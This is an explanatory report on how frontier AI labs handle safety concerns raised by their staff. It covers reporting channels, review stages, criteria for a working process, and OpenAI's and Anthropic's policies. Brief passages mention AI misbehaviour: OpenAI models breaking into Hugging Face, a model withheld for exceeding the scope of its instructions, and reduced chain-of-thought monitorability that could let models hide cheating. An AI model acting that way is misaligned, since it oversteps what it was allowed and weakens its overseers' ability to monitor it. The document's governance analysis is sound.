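# How AI labs respond to safety concerns raised by their own staff, and how to tell a working process from a nominal one

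## How a staff concern can change a decision at an AI lab

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety concern is a staff member's belief that a model, test, release or working practice carries a risk the lab is not handling well, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. The pathway is the whole route from noticing the problem to the lab changing its decision or giving reasons for keeping it. Staff enter the pathway through a channel, such as a manager, a compliance inbox or an anonymous hotline. A lab can have a channel with very little process behind it. The pathway is nominal if even sound concerns have no effect on the lab's decisions.

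### What a lab decides, and who decides it

The decisions that matter most for safety are whether to start or continue training a model, how to test it, whether to use it inside the company, and whether to release it. Outsiders mostly hear about release decisions. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

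The earlier decisions can matter just as much, because a capable model can do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers research and internal deployment as well as external deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Before that, in August 2026, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

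So a lab can stop a release or a training run, but neither news report attributes the stop to a staff concern. A company may well act on a public incident or alarming test results when it would not act on a researcher's memo.

At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without it. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) sits above management and is a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to OpenAI (2025), the SSC can delay a release while safety concerns remain open, and Fortune (2025) also described it as able to halt releases.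 Both sources describe power over releases, not training runs. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee, and in September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, would join it.

Some of this is changing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, that its research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain.

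At Anthropic, management under chief executive Dario Amodei runs the company, and an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), oversees its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The board has authority over them, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of the directors. How much the Trust constrains anyone is disputed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes both the Trust and the board as weak and open to investors' influence.

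Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its leaders answer to Alphabet's executives and, above them, to Alphabet's board.

### Why staff often see the problem first

The most obvious reason a staff concern can change a decision is that staff work with a model for months before release and see the failed tests, the shortcuts and the arguments over what a result means. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that many potentially catastrophic risks could emerge long before the public gets a model, which makes insiders vital for spotting dangers in internal use.

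Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is cheating or hiding something. Monitorability is how well this works. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was among those looking for the cause of a drop in monitorability in the company's Astra-class models. An outsider would struggle to detect such a drop during training, let alone trace it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (October 2026), Korbak, Wang and Balesni told OpenAI's oversight bodies that safety staff "see risks before anyone else", and urged the company not to go ahead with developments that would reduce monitorability further.

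OpenAI had fired all three the week before. It denies that the dismissals were related to the safety concerns they raised and says it agrees with them about preserving monitorability, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*.

Three people who have just lost their jobs have an interest in saying that people like them are valuable. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists "employee escalation" among the ways the company detects safety incidents. The list includes automated monitoring, user feedback and notices from regulators or the press as well, so staff are not always the first to spot an incident. Automated monitors will probably be first to detect more and more of the incidents they can recognise. They seem less likely to detect that a test measures the wrong thing, or that a launch date leaves no time to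 act on the results.

### The six stages

Imagine an engineer who tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. She thinks the tests understate what a new model can do, because the testers gave it poor tools and too little time. The release is three weeks away. Six things have to happen for her concern to affect the release.

1. Someone notices the problem. The engineer needs access to the results, and enough slack in her week to look at them twice.
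2. She raises it, with her manager, in a launch meeting or through a formal channel. If she expects to pay for it, she may not.
3. The concern reaches a person obliged to answer. A sympathetic colleague who forwards her message has no such obligation, and neither does a busy executive who reads it.
4. Someone examines it on its merits. This examiner has to find out whether the tests really do understate the model, which could mean running them again with better tools.
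5. Someone with authority makes a decision: delay the release, add safeguards, or go ahead and give reasons.
6. The lab carries out the decision in time. Better tests that finish a week after the release protect nobody during that week.

A concern is actionable when someone with authority must examine and answer it, and it can change the decision if it is sound. The process can work even if the engineer who raised the concern persuades no one. For example, the examiner might rerun the tests and find that the model does no better.

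A concern must pass all six stages to change a decision, so losses at each stage compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each stage lets through 80% of sound concerns and that the stages fail independently of one another. Only about 26% of sound concerns would then change anything (0.8 to the sixth power). At 90% per stage, the figure would be about 53%. The stages surely don't fail independently, since a lab that frightens its staff probably examines their concerns badly too. Still, the example shows how a company can point to decent arrangements at every stage and lose most sound concerns.

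Under OpenAI's new rules for automated monitoring, as Help Net Security described them, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to show that an alert suggesting a model has crossed a critical security boundary is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI's published policy on staff concerns has no comparable default to pause while the engineer's concern is unresolved, so the release date can arrive before anyone has settled it. Some of the difference is reasonable, because a breached boundary is far easier to verify than a weak test.

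### Why a safety concern differs from a misconduct report

A misconduct report is a claim that someone has broken a law or a company policy. Corporate hotlines exist mainly for such reports and handle them fairly well. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and works out whether a breach occurred. If one did, management disciplines whoever was responsible. The rule existed before the report, so the investigator can judge the conduct against it.

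An investigator would have almost nothing to work with in the engineer's case, because nobody lied or broke a rule. She objects to a decision rather than to anyone's behaviour, and her own managers have probably made that decision already. Competent colleagues may disagree with her about the same results, because the dispute is about what a determined user could get out of the model, and the evidence may not settle that before the release. An investigator looking for a breach would be right to close the file, but the risk would remain.

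OpenAI now treats safety concerns separately from reports of misconduct. Its 2024 policy centred on a duty to report misconduct and breaches of law or policy (OpenAI, 2024). The January 2026 version defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society (OpenAI, 2026). AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowing protections at AI companies, had complained that the policy's scope was confusing and considered the separate category a partial fix.

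A credible allegation of misconduct leads to an investigation, while a safety concern goes to the compliance team and subject-matter experts for a review that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The review is meant to determine whether the right decision makers are acting, or have acted, on sufficient information. Taken literally, that is a question about procedure, so the reviewers could find that the right people had seen the engineer's results and close the matter without anyone judging whether she was correct.

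This design has some merit. Compliance officers are in no position to overrule biologists, and they can pass a concern up to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC. Transformer reported that executives also worry about making their companies unmanageable. They have reason to, since a lab that opened a formal inquiry into every technical disagreement would get little done. So the review looks reasonable as a way to route concerns to people who can judge them, but much less convincing as a substitute for their judgment.

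The categories are also harder to tell apart in practice than in their definitions. At OpenAI, an intentional violation of a safety policy is misconduct, while "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" is an example of a safety concern. A person who notices that a team skipped a required step often won't know whether the omission was intentional.

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for lab staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), explains that a developer that departs from its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. An employee who objects when a lab skips a test promised in its framework may therefore be reporting a breach of the law. If the lab runs the promised test but the test is a bad one, the objection is most likely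 still a disagreement about technical judgment.

### The 2024 letter that made the question public

The argument over staff concerns reached a wide audience on 4 June 2024, when thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter. AIWI traces the group's origin to Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity. TIME counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees among the signers and two people from Google DeepMind. Six signers withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name.

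Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that labs hold information the public lacks about what the models can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the risks are. The labs had only weak obligations to share any of it with governments, and none to share it with civil society. Staff were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the companies themselves. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower law did not help much because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

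The signers asked the companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, the companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with people's vested pay. Under the second, they would set up a verifiably anonymous process for taking concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Under the third, they would support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets were protected. Under the fourth, they would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should try it before going public.

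All four principles protect raising a concern or help it reach someone, but none requires a company to examine the concern or explain what it decided. That is understandable from people who were still fighting for permission to speak. However, a lab could grant nearly everything in the letter and still have only a nominal process.

OpenAI replied the same day. In a statement reported in Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024), the company agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. It confirmed that it had released all former employees from non-disparagement agreements and stressed that open discussion must not compromise the security of its technology. The hotline, then about two months old, sent concerns to teams inside the company, according to OpenAI's announcement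 of the revised policy (2026). The signers had asked for a process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation.

Google DeepMind made no public comment and did not answer TIME. A year later, the only public policy covering its staff was Alphabet's group-wide code of conduct, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). No current Anthropic employee had signed the letter. An Anthropic cofounder later said the company had begun removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements on 1 June, three days before the letter appeared.

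California's legislators went further than the labs had. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, was published in June 2025 and named whistleblower protections among the key instruments for making AI companies more transparent. Newsom signed SB 53 that September. Large developers must now give staff who work on risk an anonymous internal process for reporting catastrophic dangers and violations of the act. They must also send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken, according to the text that Kodama and Chen quote. The signers of the 2024 letter had not asked that labs be required to reply. The provision does not specify who should judge whether the concern is right, or require the lab to wait for that judgment before it trains or releases the model.

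## Criteria for telling a working pathway from a nominal one

A pathway works if sound concerns change decisions that would otherwise have stood, including ones that are expensive or difficult to change, and unsound concerns mostly don't. Applying this test requires comparing what the lab did with what it would have done if nobody had spoken up.

The most convincing evidence of a working pathway is a case where management had committed to a plan, an employee raised a concern, and management then gave up something it wanted. The engineer who thinks her lab's tests understate how much a new model could help someone make a biological weapon might raise her concern and see the release postponed by two weeks. But the launch team may have been about to postpone anyway because of an unrelated fault, in which case her concern changed nothing. If the lab instead keeps the date and adds a sentence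 about the limits of its testing to the model's documentation, she has changed something, but the lab has given up almost nothing.

### Why unsound concerns matter too

Suppose staff at each of two labs raise 20 concerns, of which 10 are sound. Lab A changes course for five of the sound concerns and five of the unsound ones. Lab B changes course for nine sound concerns and one unsound one. Both can truthfully announce that half of all staff concerns led to a change. At Lab A, though, sound concerns were no more likely to lead to a change than unsound ones, so the lab isn't learning anything from its staff and could have got the same results by tossing a coin.

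More generally, let *s* be the share of sound concerns that change a decision and *u* the share of unsound concerns that do. The gap, *s* − *u*, roughly measures how much a concern's soundness affects the decision. It is 0.8 at Lab B and zero at Lab A. It is also zero at a lab that rejects every concern and at a lab that changes its decision in response to every one.

However, dismissing a sound concern can do far more harm than acting on an unsound one. Postponing a safe release by two weeks is annoying and expensive, while releasing a model that helps someone make a weapon could be catastrophic. So a lab should accept that some unsound concerns will change its decisions, especially when the change is cheap or temporary. A lab that never delayed a release for a false alarm would almost certainly be rejecting many sound concerns.

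A concern is sound, as the term is used here, if a fair examination of the evidence available at the time would show that the lab isn't handling a risk well. It can be sound even if no harm follows. The engineer could be right about the tests, and the release could still pass without incident because nobody dangerous happened to try to misuse the model. A concern is substantiated only when an examiner has found it to be correct, so a sound concern can go unsubstantiated. If the examiner is careless, very few concerns will be substantiated, and outsiders will think the lab is careful and its staff are easily alarmed.

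Research on whistleblowing covers about half of this test. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), Janet Near and Marcia Miceli called empirical research on what makes whistleblowers effective "woefully absent" and proposed a model to get it started. They defined whistleblowing as effective to the extent that the wrongful practice ends at least partly because of it, and within a reasonable time. This definition is also counterfactual, and its time limit rules out a fix that arrives after the damage. They also proposed that whistleblowing works better when the person who receives the report is powerful, if that person supports the whistleblower.

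Their definition assumes there is a wrongful practice to end, so it doesn't cover concerns that turn out to be unsound. It therefore suits fraud better than a dispute over test results, where part of the job is to find out who is right.

### Eight criteria and their imitations

Nobody can rerun a release decision without the engineer's concern to see whether it mattered. Employees and outsiders therefore have to look for features of the process that make sound concerns likely to change decisions. Most of these features follow from the six stages a concern passes through. An appeal and a record are meant to catch mistakes at any stage.

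| Criterion | What it would mean for the engineer | A common imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe to raise | She loses nothing by speaking, even if she turns out to be wrong | A listening session where staff speak freely and managers remember who did |
| Reaches someone obliged to answer | A named person owes her a reply | A warm thank-you from an executive who owes her nothing further |
| Independent examination | Someone with no stake in the launch date checks the tests | The launch team reviews its own tests |
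| Authority over the decision | The finding goes to someone who can delay the release and who must either act on it or overrule it | A task force of respected researchers without powers |
| Written reasons | She receives an answer to her evidence | A notice that the review is complete |
| A deadline before the decision takes effect | She has the answer before the release | A promise to improve the tests for the next model |
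| A route of appeal | She can go to a body that didn't make the decision | An invitation to discuss it again with the same executive |
| A record that can be checked | An outsider could later establish what she raised, when, and what the lab did | A yearly statement that the company takes concerns seriously |

Executives should thank people who raise concerns, and a listening session may turn up problems that no hotline would. Such practices can be honest, but they become imitations of a working pathway when a lab offers them in place of one.

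Some evidence for several of these criteria comes from Public Concern at Work, a British charity that advises whistleblowers by telephone. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, coded the advisers' notes on 1,000 callers from 2009 and 2010, of whom 868 had already raised their concern with someone. About half (52%) had gone first to their line manager and another 22% to higher management. Callers most often said that nobody did anything. Only 16% thought their first attempt had triggered a serious investigation, compared with 25% for the second attempt. The increase might mean that persistence helps, or only that people with weaker cases gave up.

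More than half of the 868 callers raised their concern at least twice, and they tended to look for a more independent recipient each time. Specialist channels such as compliance teams and hotlines seemed to trigger more investigations than managers did. But in at least half of those cases the caller didn't trust the investigation, for example because they distrusted the person running it. Vandekerckhove and Phillips also describe Dworkin and Baucus's earlier analysis of 33 legal cases about employees fired for whistleblowing. Those who reported internally usually failed to stop the wrongdoing, partly because most of them had reported it directly to managers who were involved in it.

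All of this fits the criteria on obligation, independence and appeal, but it isn't strong evidence for them. People whose employers fixed the problem have little reason to ring an advice line, and people who sue after a dismissal are even less typical. About 40% of the callers worked in health, social care or education, the largest sectors. The researchers also couldn't tell which callers were mistaken, so some of the inaction may have been correct.

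The deadline is the criterion a lab can most easily appear to meet. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it, and normally sends an update within 30 days. The policy's procedure for AI safety concerns includes none of these commitments. Under that procedure, the compliance team helps to ensure "timely consideration" and tells the employee when the review has ended. Adding the 30-day limit wouldn't help the engineer much, since the release is three weeks away. A useful deadline for a safety concern has to depend on the date of the decision.

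A lab doesn't need all eight features for every concern. OpenAI tells staff that safety concerns are often best raised in ordinary research, product and launch discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. That seems right. If the engineer's manager reruns the tests the same afternoon, the engineer doesn't need a route of appeal. The formal features matter for concerns that ordinary discussion doesn't settle, which are likely to include the ones the lab would lose most by acting on.

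A lab could also have all eight features on paper and still fail the central test, for instance by choosing an examiner who always sides with management.

### How the losses add up

Here is a worked example, again with invented numbers. Staff at a lab notice 20 serious problems in a year, all of them real.

| Step | Share that gets through | Problems left |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice a problem | – | 20 |
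| Someone raises it | 60% | 12 |
| It reaches someone who must answer | 70% | 8.4 |
| Someone examines it on its merits | 60% | 5.0 |
| It changes the decision | 50% | 2.5 |
| The lab acts in time | 80% | 2.0 |

The lab corrects only about two of the 20 problems.

If the lab runs a campaign to encourage speaking up, and the share of problems that someone raises goes from 60% to 90%, it corrects about 3 problems. If it leaves reporting alone and instead raises the share of examined concerns that change the decision from 50% to 90%, it corrects about 3.6. The number corrected grows in proportion to the rate that improves, by a factor of 1.5 for the campaign and 1.8 for the change in decisions. Improving decisions helps more here only because that step had the lowest rate and so the most room to improve.

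The campaign might achieve even less. Suppose the examiners only have time for five concerns a year. With 90% reporting, 12.6 concerns reach someone who must answer, but the examiners still examine only five, and the lab still corrects two. Some of the extra reports will also be unsound and take up examiners' time, so the number of corrections could fall.

Improving decisions, on the other hand, might also improve reporting. In *A Word to the Wise*, Miceli, Near and Dworkin found that most people who see wrongdoing don't act on it, often because they believe that nobody will do anything. They added that this belief is often well founded. If staff at the imaginary lab saw concerns change decisions 90% of the time, and the reporting rate rose from 60% to 75% as a result, the lab would correct about 4.5 problems. Nobody knows how large this effect would be at a real lab, but it seems fairly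 safe to expect that reporting would increase.

A lab that wants to look responsive will find a campaign to encourage reporting much more attractive than changing more decisions in response to staff concerns. Posters and a new hotline are cheap, and the number of reports visibly rises. If the lab changes more decisions, executives sometimes lose arguments they would otherwise have won.

### Why a nominal pathway can look healthy

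A nominal pathway may be hard to spot from staff complaints. Staff may not always be able to tell when nobody is considering their concerns, and those who notice may leave.

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of what people do when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called "exit", or complain, which he called "voice". His theory grew out of a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which ran badly even though trucks competed with them for freight. Hirschman suggested that the competition was part of the problem, because the customers who would have complained loudest switched to trucks, and the railway's managers, who could count on public money, hardly missed them. Loyalty keeps people complaining for longer before they leave, and the possibility of their leaving gives the complaints some force.

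If the safety researchers who care most give up and leave an AI lab, the remaining staff will raise fewer concerns and probably report being happier with how management handles them. A falling number of concerns could therefore mean either that the lab is fixing its problems or that it has driven out the people who would mention them.

Hirschman also described how officials in the Johnson administration who doubted the Vietnam War settled into the role of accepted dissenters. Their colleagues felt better after hearing them out, but discounted what they said because everyone knew in advance what it would be. A lab could easily treat its most worried safety researcher the same way, even if colleagues are fond of that person.

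Organisational psychologists use the term "pseudo voice" for asking people's opinions with no intention of considering them. An operator at a textile printing factory described it to researchers, saying that "it's already been agreed upon before they even ask your opinion". A team of researchers then looked for its effects at a Dutch healthcare institution, where they invited 325 employees to complete a survey and 137 did. The employees rated, on seven-point scales, how much opportunity they had to influence decisions, how far their manager disregarded their input, how often they spoke up, and how much conflict there was in their team.

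Employees with more opportunity to influence decisions spoke up more, but this link was weaker among those who felt more disregarded. Those who spoke up less also reported more conflict. The researchers concluded that inviting opinions backfires when employees think the invitation is insincere.

The study is decent evidence that an insincere invitation to speak up stops helping, but much weaker evidence that it does more harm than no invitation at all. Most of the employees thought their managers did listen, and the average rating for disregard was 2.08 out of 7. Having a say was associated with more speaking up and, through it, less conflict when perceived disregard was below about 2.5. Above that level, the effect was no longer statistically significant. A single survey also can't establish causation, since managers may disregard people who seldom speak.

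Fourteen managers answered the same questions and admitted to slightly more disregard (2.50) than their employees perceived. The difference is small and comes from a very small group, but if it holds elsewhere, asking staff whether they feel heard will make some nominal pathways look fine. The company gains from employees' mistake for a while, because people who believe they have a say tend to trust their managers more and work harder. The researchers doubted that this could last through repeated decisions, because employees would eventually see that their input made no difference. At an AI lab, staff would see this only if they learned what had happened to earlier concerns.

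Staff can also mistake a working pathway for a nominal one. Managers may take a concern seriously and change something because of it, but never tell the person who raised it, who then concludes that nobody listened. Giving staff written reasons for decisions helps with both mistakes.

### When leaders hear a concern and reject it

Leaders can consider a concern fully and be right to reject it. They may know about a safeguard that another team is adding, or have seen the same worry prove unfounded on three earlier models. A test that counted every rejection as a failure would reward labs for accepting concerns regardless of merit.

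OpenAI makes a similar point in its policy, which asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether the people who made it meant well, reasoned soundly and had a real debate before deciding. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is true, and the central test allows for it. A working pathway will disappoint many people, because the concerns it turns away are mostly unsound and few people think their own concern is unsound.

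The engineer can't easily check those three conditions. She can't see intent, and well-meaning people still make bad decisions under deadline. She may not have been present for the debate. Sound reasoning matters most, but she can judge it only if someone shows it to her. Under the policy, the compliance team tells her when the review has concluded and communicates outcomes "to the extent appropriate," but it is not required to give her the reasons.

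In a reasoned refusal, leaders respond to an employee's evidence and tell her which part of the concern they reject. They might think she is wrong on the facts, because an examiner reran the tests with better tools and more time and the model did no better. They might agree that the tests understate what the model can do but think the safeguards would stop a malicious user anyway. Or they might accept everything she says and release the model because they think the benefits are worth the risk.

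She can act on any of these answers, for example by checking the rerun or asking who tested the safeguards. A decision to accept the risk should come with the name of the person who accepted it. This answer deserves the most suspicion, because the leaders gain from the release, while most of the people exposed to the danger are outside the company and had no part in the debate. One such decision might be defensible, but a lab that regularly concedes that its staff are right about an unhandled risk and proceeds anyway fails the central test, however candid it is about its reasons.

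One way to test a reply such as "we considered this carefully and are comfortable with our approach" is to imagine sending it to someone with a completely different concern, such as cybersecurity or a model deceiving its users. If it would fit equally well there, it hasn't addressed the engineer's concern.

Another good sign is that leaders commit in advance to what would change their minds. Before the rerun, they could write down how much better the model would have to perform for them to delay the release. If no result could have delayed it, the rerun was for show, even if the people who ran it were honest and thorough. Reasons written after the release are also weaker evidence, because by then the author has a decision to defend.

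Leaders will sometimes have good grounds for not telling an employee who raised a concern everything. For example, a full answer about biological weapons tests might itself be dangerous to circulate. Leaders still need reasons for their answer in such cases, but they can give her a shorter version and give the complete one to whoever would hear her appeal.

Skivenes and Trygstad used the term "strong whistleblowing" for cases where an employee has to report misconduct again because the first report brought no improvement, explanation or clarification. In their study of the Norwegian public sector, summarised by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 36% of whistleblowers had to do so. By this definition, an employer that explains itself has responded, even if it changed nothing. The standard for safety concerns should probably be higher, since an explanation can be wrong and an appeal body may need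 to say so.

Even with good reasons in hand, the engineer can't learn much about her employer from one refusal. Suppose, with more invented numbers, that one concern in five is sound, and that a working lab changes course for 90% of sound concerns and 10% of unsound ones. That lab still rejects 74% of all concerns, while a nominal lab rejects all of them, so a single rejection is only about a third more likely at the nominal lab. Ten rejections in a row are much stronger evidence, because they would happen at the working lab only about 5% of the time.

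If only one concern in 20 is sound, the chance of ten straight rejections at the working lab rises to 22%. Management can therefore always attribute a run of rejections to poor concerns from staff. That might be true, but there is little reason to believe it unless someone independent has examined the concerns.

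## Setting up reporting channels: what staff can report and to whom

Employees need somewhere to take concerns that ordinary discussion doesn't settle. A lab that sets up a reporting channel has to decide what people can report, who can use the channel, who reads the reports, how anonymous reporting works, and when a conversation counts as a report. OpenAI and Anthropic have published fuller policies than any other frontier lab, and their policies differ on most of these points.

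| | OpenAI (January 2026) | Anthropic (December 2025, revised February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Misconduct and any good-faith safety concern | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| Who can use it | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners |
| Who receives a safety report | The Compliance team | The RSO by default, or another senior recipient whom the reporter chooses |
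| Anonymous reporting | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through an outside company's platform |
| When a conversation becomes a report | When the employee escalates it to Compliance | When someone formally submits it |

### What staff can report

A reporting channel with a broad scope spares staff from classifying what they have seen. Someone who isn't sure her worry counts may well keep quiet, and a new kind of risk is hard to classify because no rule covers it yet. But a channel that accepts only reports of written policy breaches is easier to run, and complaints about company strategy don't swamp it.

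OpenAI accepts a broad range of reports. It tells staff who aren't sure whether something amounts to misconduct to report it anyway, and its definition of a safety concern covers almost any risk of harm from its technology. Its previous policy was much narrower. In 2024, OpenAI referred concerns about product launches to the teams responsible for the subject, so the engineer who thinks her lab's biological weapons tests are too weak could have been sent back to the people she was arguing with.

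The new policy gives staff an incentive to accuse colleagues of misconduct, though. OpenAI's two-day and 30-day deadlines cover only misconduct, which includes intentional violations of safety policies. If the engineer wants those deadlines, her best option is to allege that a colleague broke the rules on purpose, even though she may not know what anyone intended. The accusation would make suspects of colleagues who might have helped her. OpenAI could remove this incentive by acknowledging safety concerns just as quickly and setting a separate deadline for replying to them.

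OpenAI also doesn't clearly cover concerns about misleading outsiders. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked labs which of five kinds of concern their whistleblowing policies covered. OpenAI ticked four, leaving out misleading communications about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public. The January 2026 policy doesn't list this among its examples either. Lying to a regulator would probably count as misconduct because it may be illegal, but giving an outside evaluator a flattering selection of results might not be illegal, and an employee who noticed it would have to argue that it created a risk of harm.

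Anthropic's policy is far narrower. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) stressed that it doesn't cover all violations of law or misconduct unrelated to the RSP. Anthropic handles those under other policies, which it had not published. At Anthropic, the engineer could use this policy only if the weak tests broke an RSP commitment, which they might not.

She could also raise her concern elsewhere. On a page last updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes three channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous channel for RSP violations. Her concern fits the forum best, but the forum seems inadequate for a concern about a release three weeks away. Although Anthropic mentions confidentiality protections for its channels,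 it describes only the RSP channel as anonymous, and it doesn't name anyone who has to answer a forum post.

Staff may have better options than outsiders can see. In the same survey, Anthropic ticked all five kinds of concern, including credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy. The published document covers only one of the five, so unpublished policies presumably cover the rest. Nobody outside the company can check how well those policies cover them.

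Tying a channel to a company's own rules also causes problems when the company has more than one set of rules. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with SB 53, while its RSP remains voluntary. It describes its anonymous safety channel as specifically for RSP violations. An employee who thinks the company has departed from the framework with legal force must either work out whether the same facts also breach the RSP or find a different policy to report under.

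Anthropic also changes what counts as a breach each time it rewrites a commitment. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, five months after the last revision of the reporting policy. A researcher who thinks a revision is itself dangerous has a safety concern, perhaps a very serious one, but no breach to report.

A lab can reasonably have a channel limited to breaches, because breaches deserve a proper investigation and it helps to have a senior person responsible for handling them. But the lab also needs a second channel, with a recipient who is just as clearly named, for concerns about decisions that follow all the rules.

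### Who can use it

Labs have reason to accept safety reports from former employees and from people they never employed, such as contractors, academic collaborators and outside evaluators. Some of these outsiders test models and see results that most employees never see. Former employees sometimes understand what worried them, or feel free to mention it, only after they leave. The main objections are that the lab would have more reports to handle and more trouble protecting confidential information. Former staff also can't look up the evidence any more, and some have a grudge. Still, the lab can reject bad reports after reading them, and excluding these people would keep out their good reports too.

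The main text of OpenAI's policy covers everyone currently providing services to the company but doesn't mention former employees. They appear, along with job applicants, suppliers and others, only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires wider protection. OpenAI also asks contractors and similar staff to report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. That makes sense for a dispute between two people at a staffing agency, but it is riskier if a contractor isn't sure who was involved, because the agency has an interest in keeping OpenAI as a client.

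Anthropic seems to do better here. Its policy is written mainly for employees and board members, but AIWI read it as also open to research partners and evaluation organisations. AIWI said it would ask the company to clarify which ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which predates both new policies, gave Anthropic and Google 10 out of 10 for the range of people they protect, and gave OpenAI 3.

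### Who receives the report

A manager understands the work and can fix some problems quickly, but may have made the decision in question. Company lawyers know the company's obligations, but the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises people to be wary of internal channels run by a legal department, because its lawyers must act in the company's interest and needn't pass complaints to the government. A board member is more independent and powerful than either, but knows less about the company's daily work and may lack the expertise to tell a serious technical objection from a confused one.

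OpenAI offers seven routes for reporting misconduct, including managers, Human Resources, Legal and Security. Staff can formally raise safety concerns by escalating to Compliance or using the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that Compliance also manages. An employee who distrusts Compliance therefore has no other formal route inside the company for a safety concern. The policy also gives her no way to go directly to the SAG or the SSC, because Compliance decides what to pass on to them.

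At Anthropic, AIWI found that reports went to the RSO, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concerned the RSO's own behaviour. The RSO knows the rules better than almost anyone, but a report that the company has broken them may also imply that the RSO has failed at the job. The president, Daniela Amodei, is the chief executive's sister, so she isn't an obvious recipient for a complaint about him. Anthropic's policy now lets reporters choose a senior recipient, which helps a good deal. This choice is most useful if the options include someone who neither runs the company nor owes their position to those who do.

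OpenAI's staff can also report concerns to outside authorities without telling the company first. OpenAI names several, including Congress and the California Attorney General, and says it protects people who report to them in good faith. It doesn't name independent evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. Elsewhere, OpenAI says its confidentiality agreements still prohibit staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

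This gap became the subject of a dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Whoever is right, staff who work with evaluators need a written rule about what they can share with them, and the policy on raising concerns doesn't contain one.

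### Anonymity when only a few people know

Anonymous reporting is much more useful if the recipient can ask questions and the reporter can answer them. Someone who receives the engineer's report will want to know which tests she means, what tools the testers lacked and what she thinks a better test would look like. If nobody can ask her, a sound concern may be dropped because one detail is missing. Two-way systems usually give the reporter a login, so that both sides can exchange messages without the company learning who is writing. OpenAI's Integrity Line allows two-way contact, and the company says it can't access metadata that would identify the sender.

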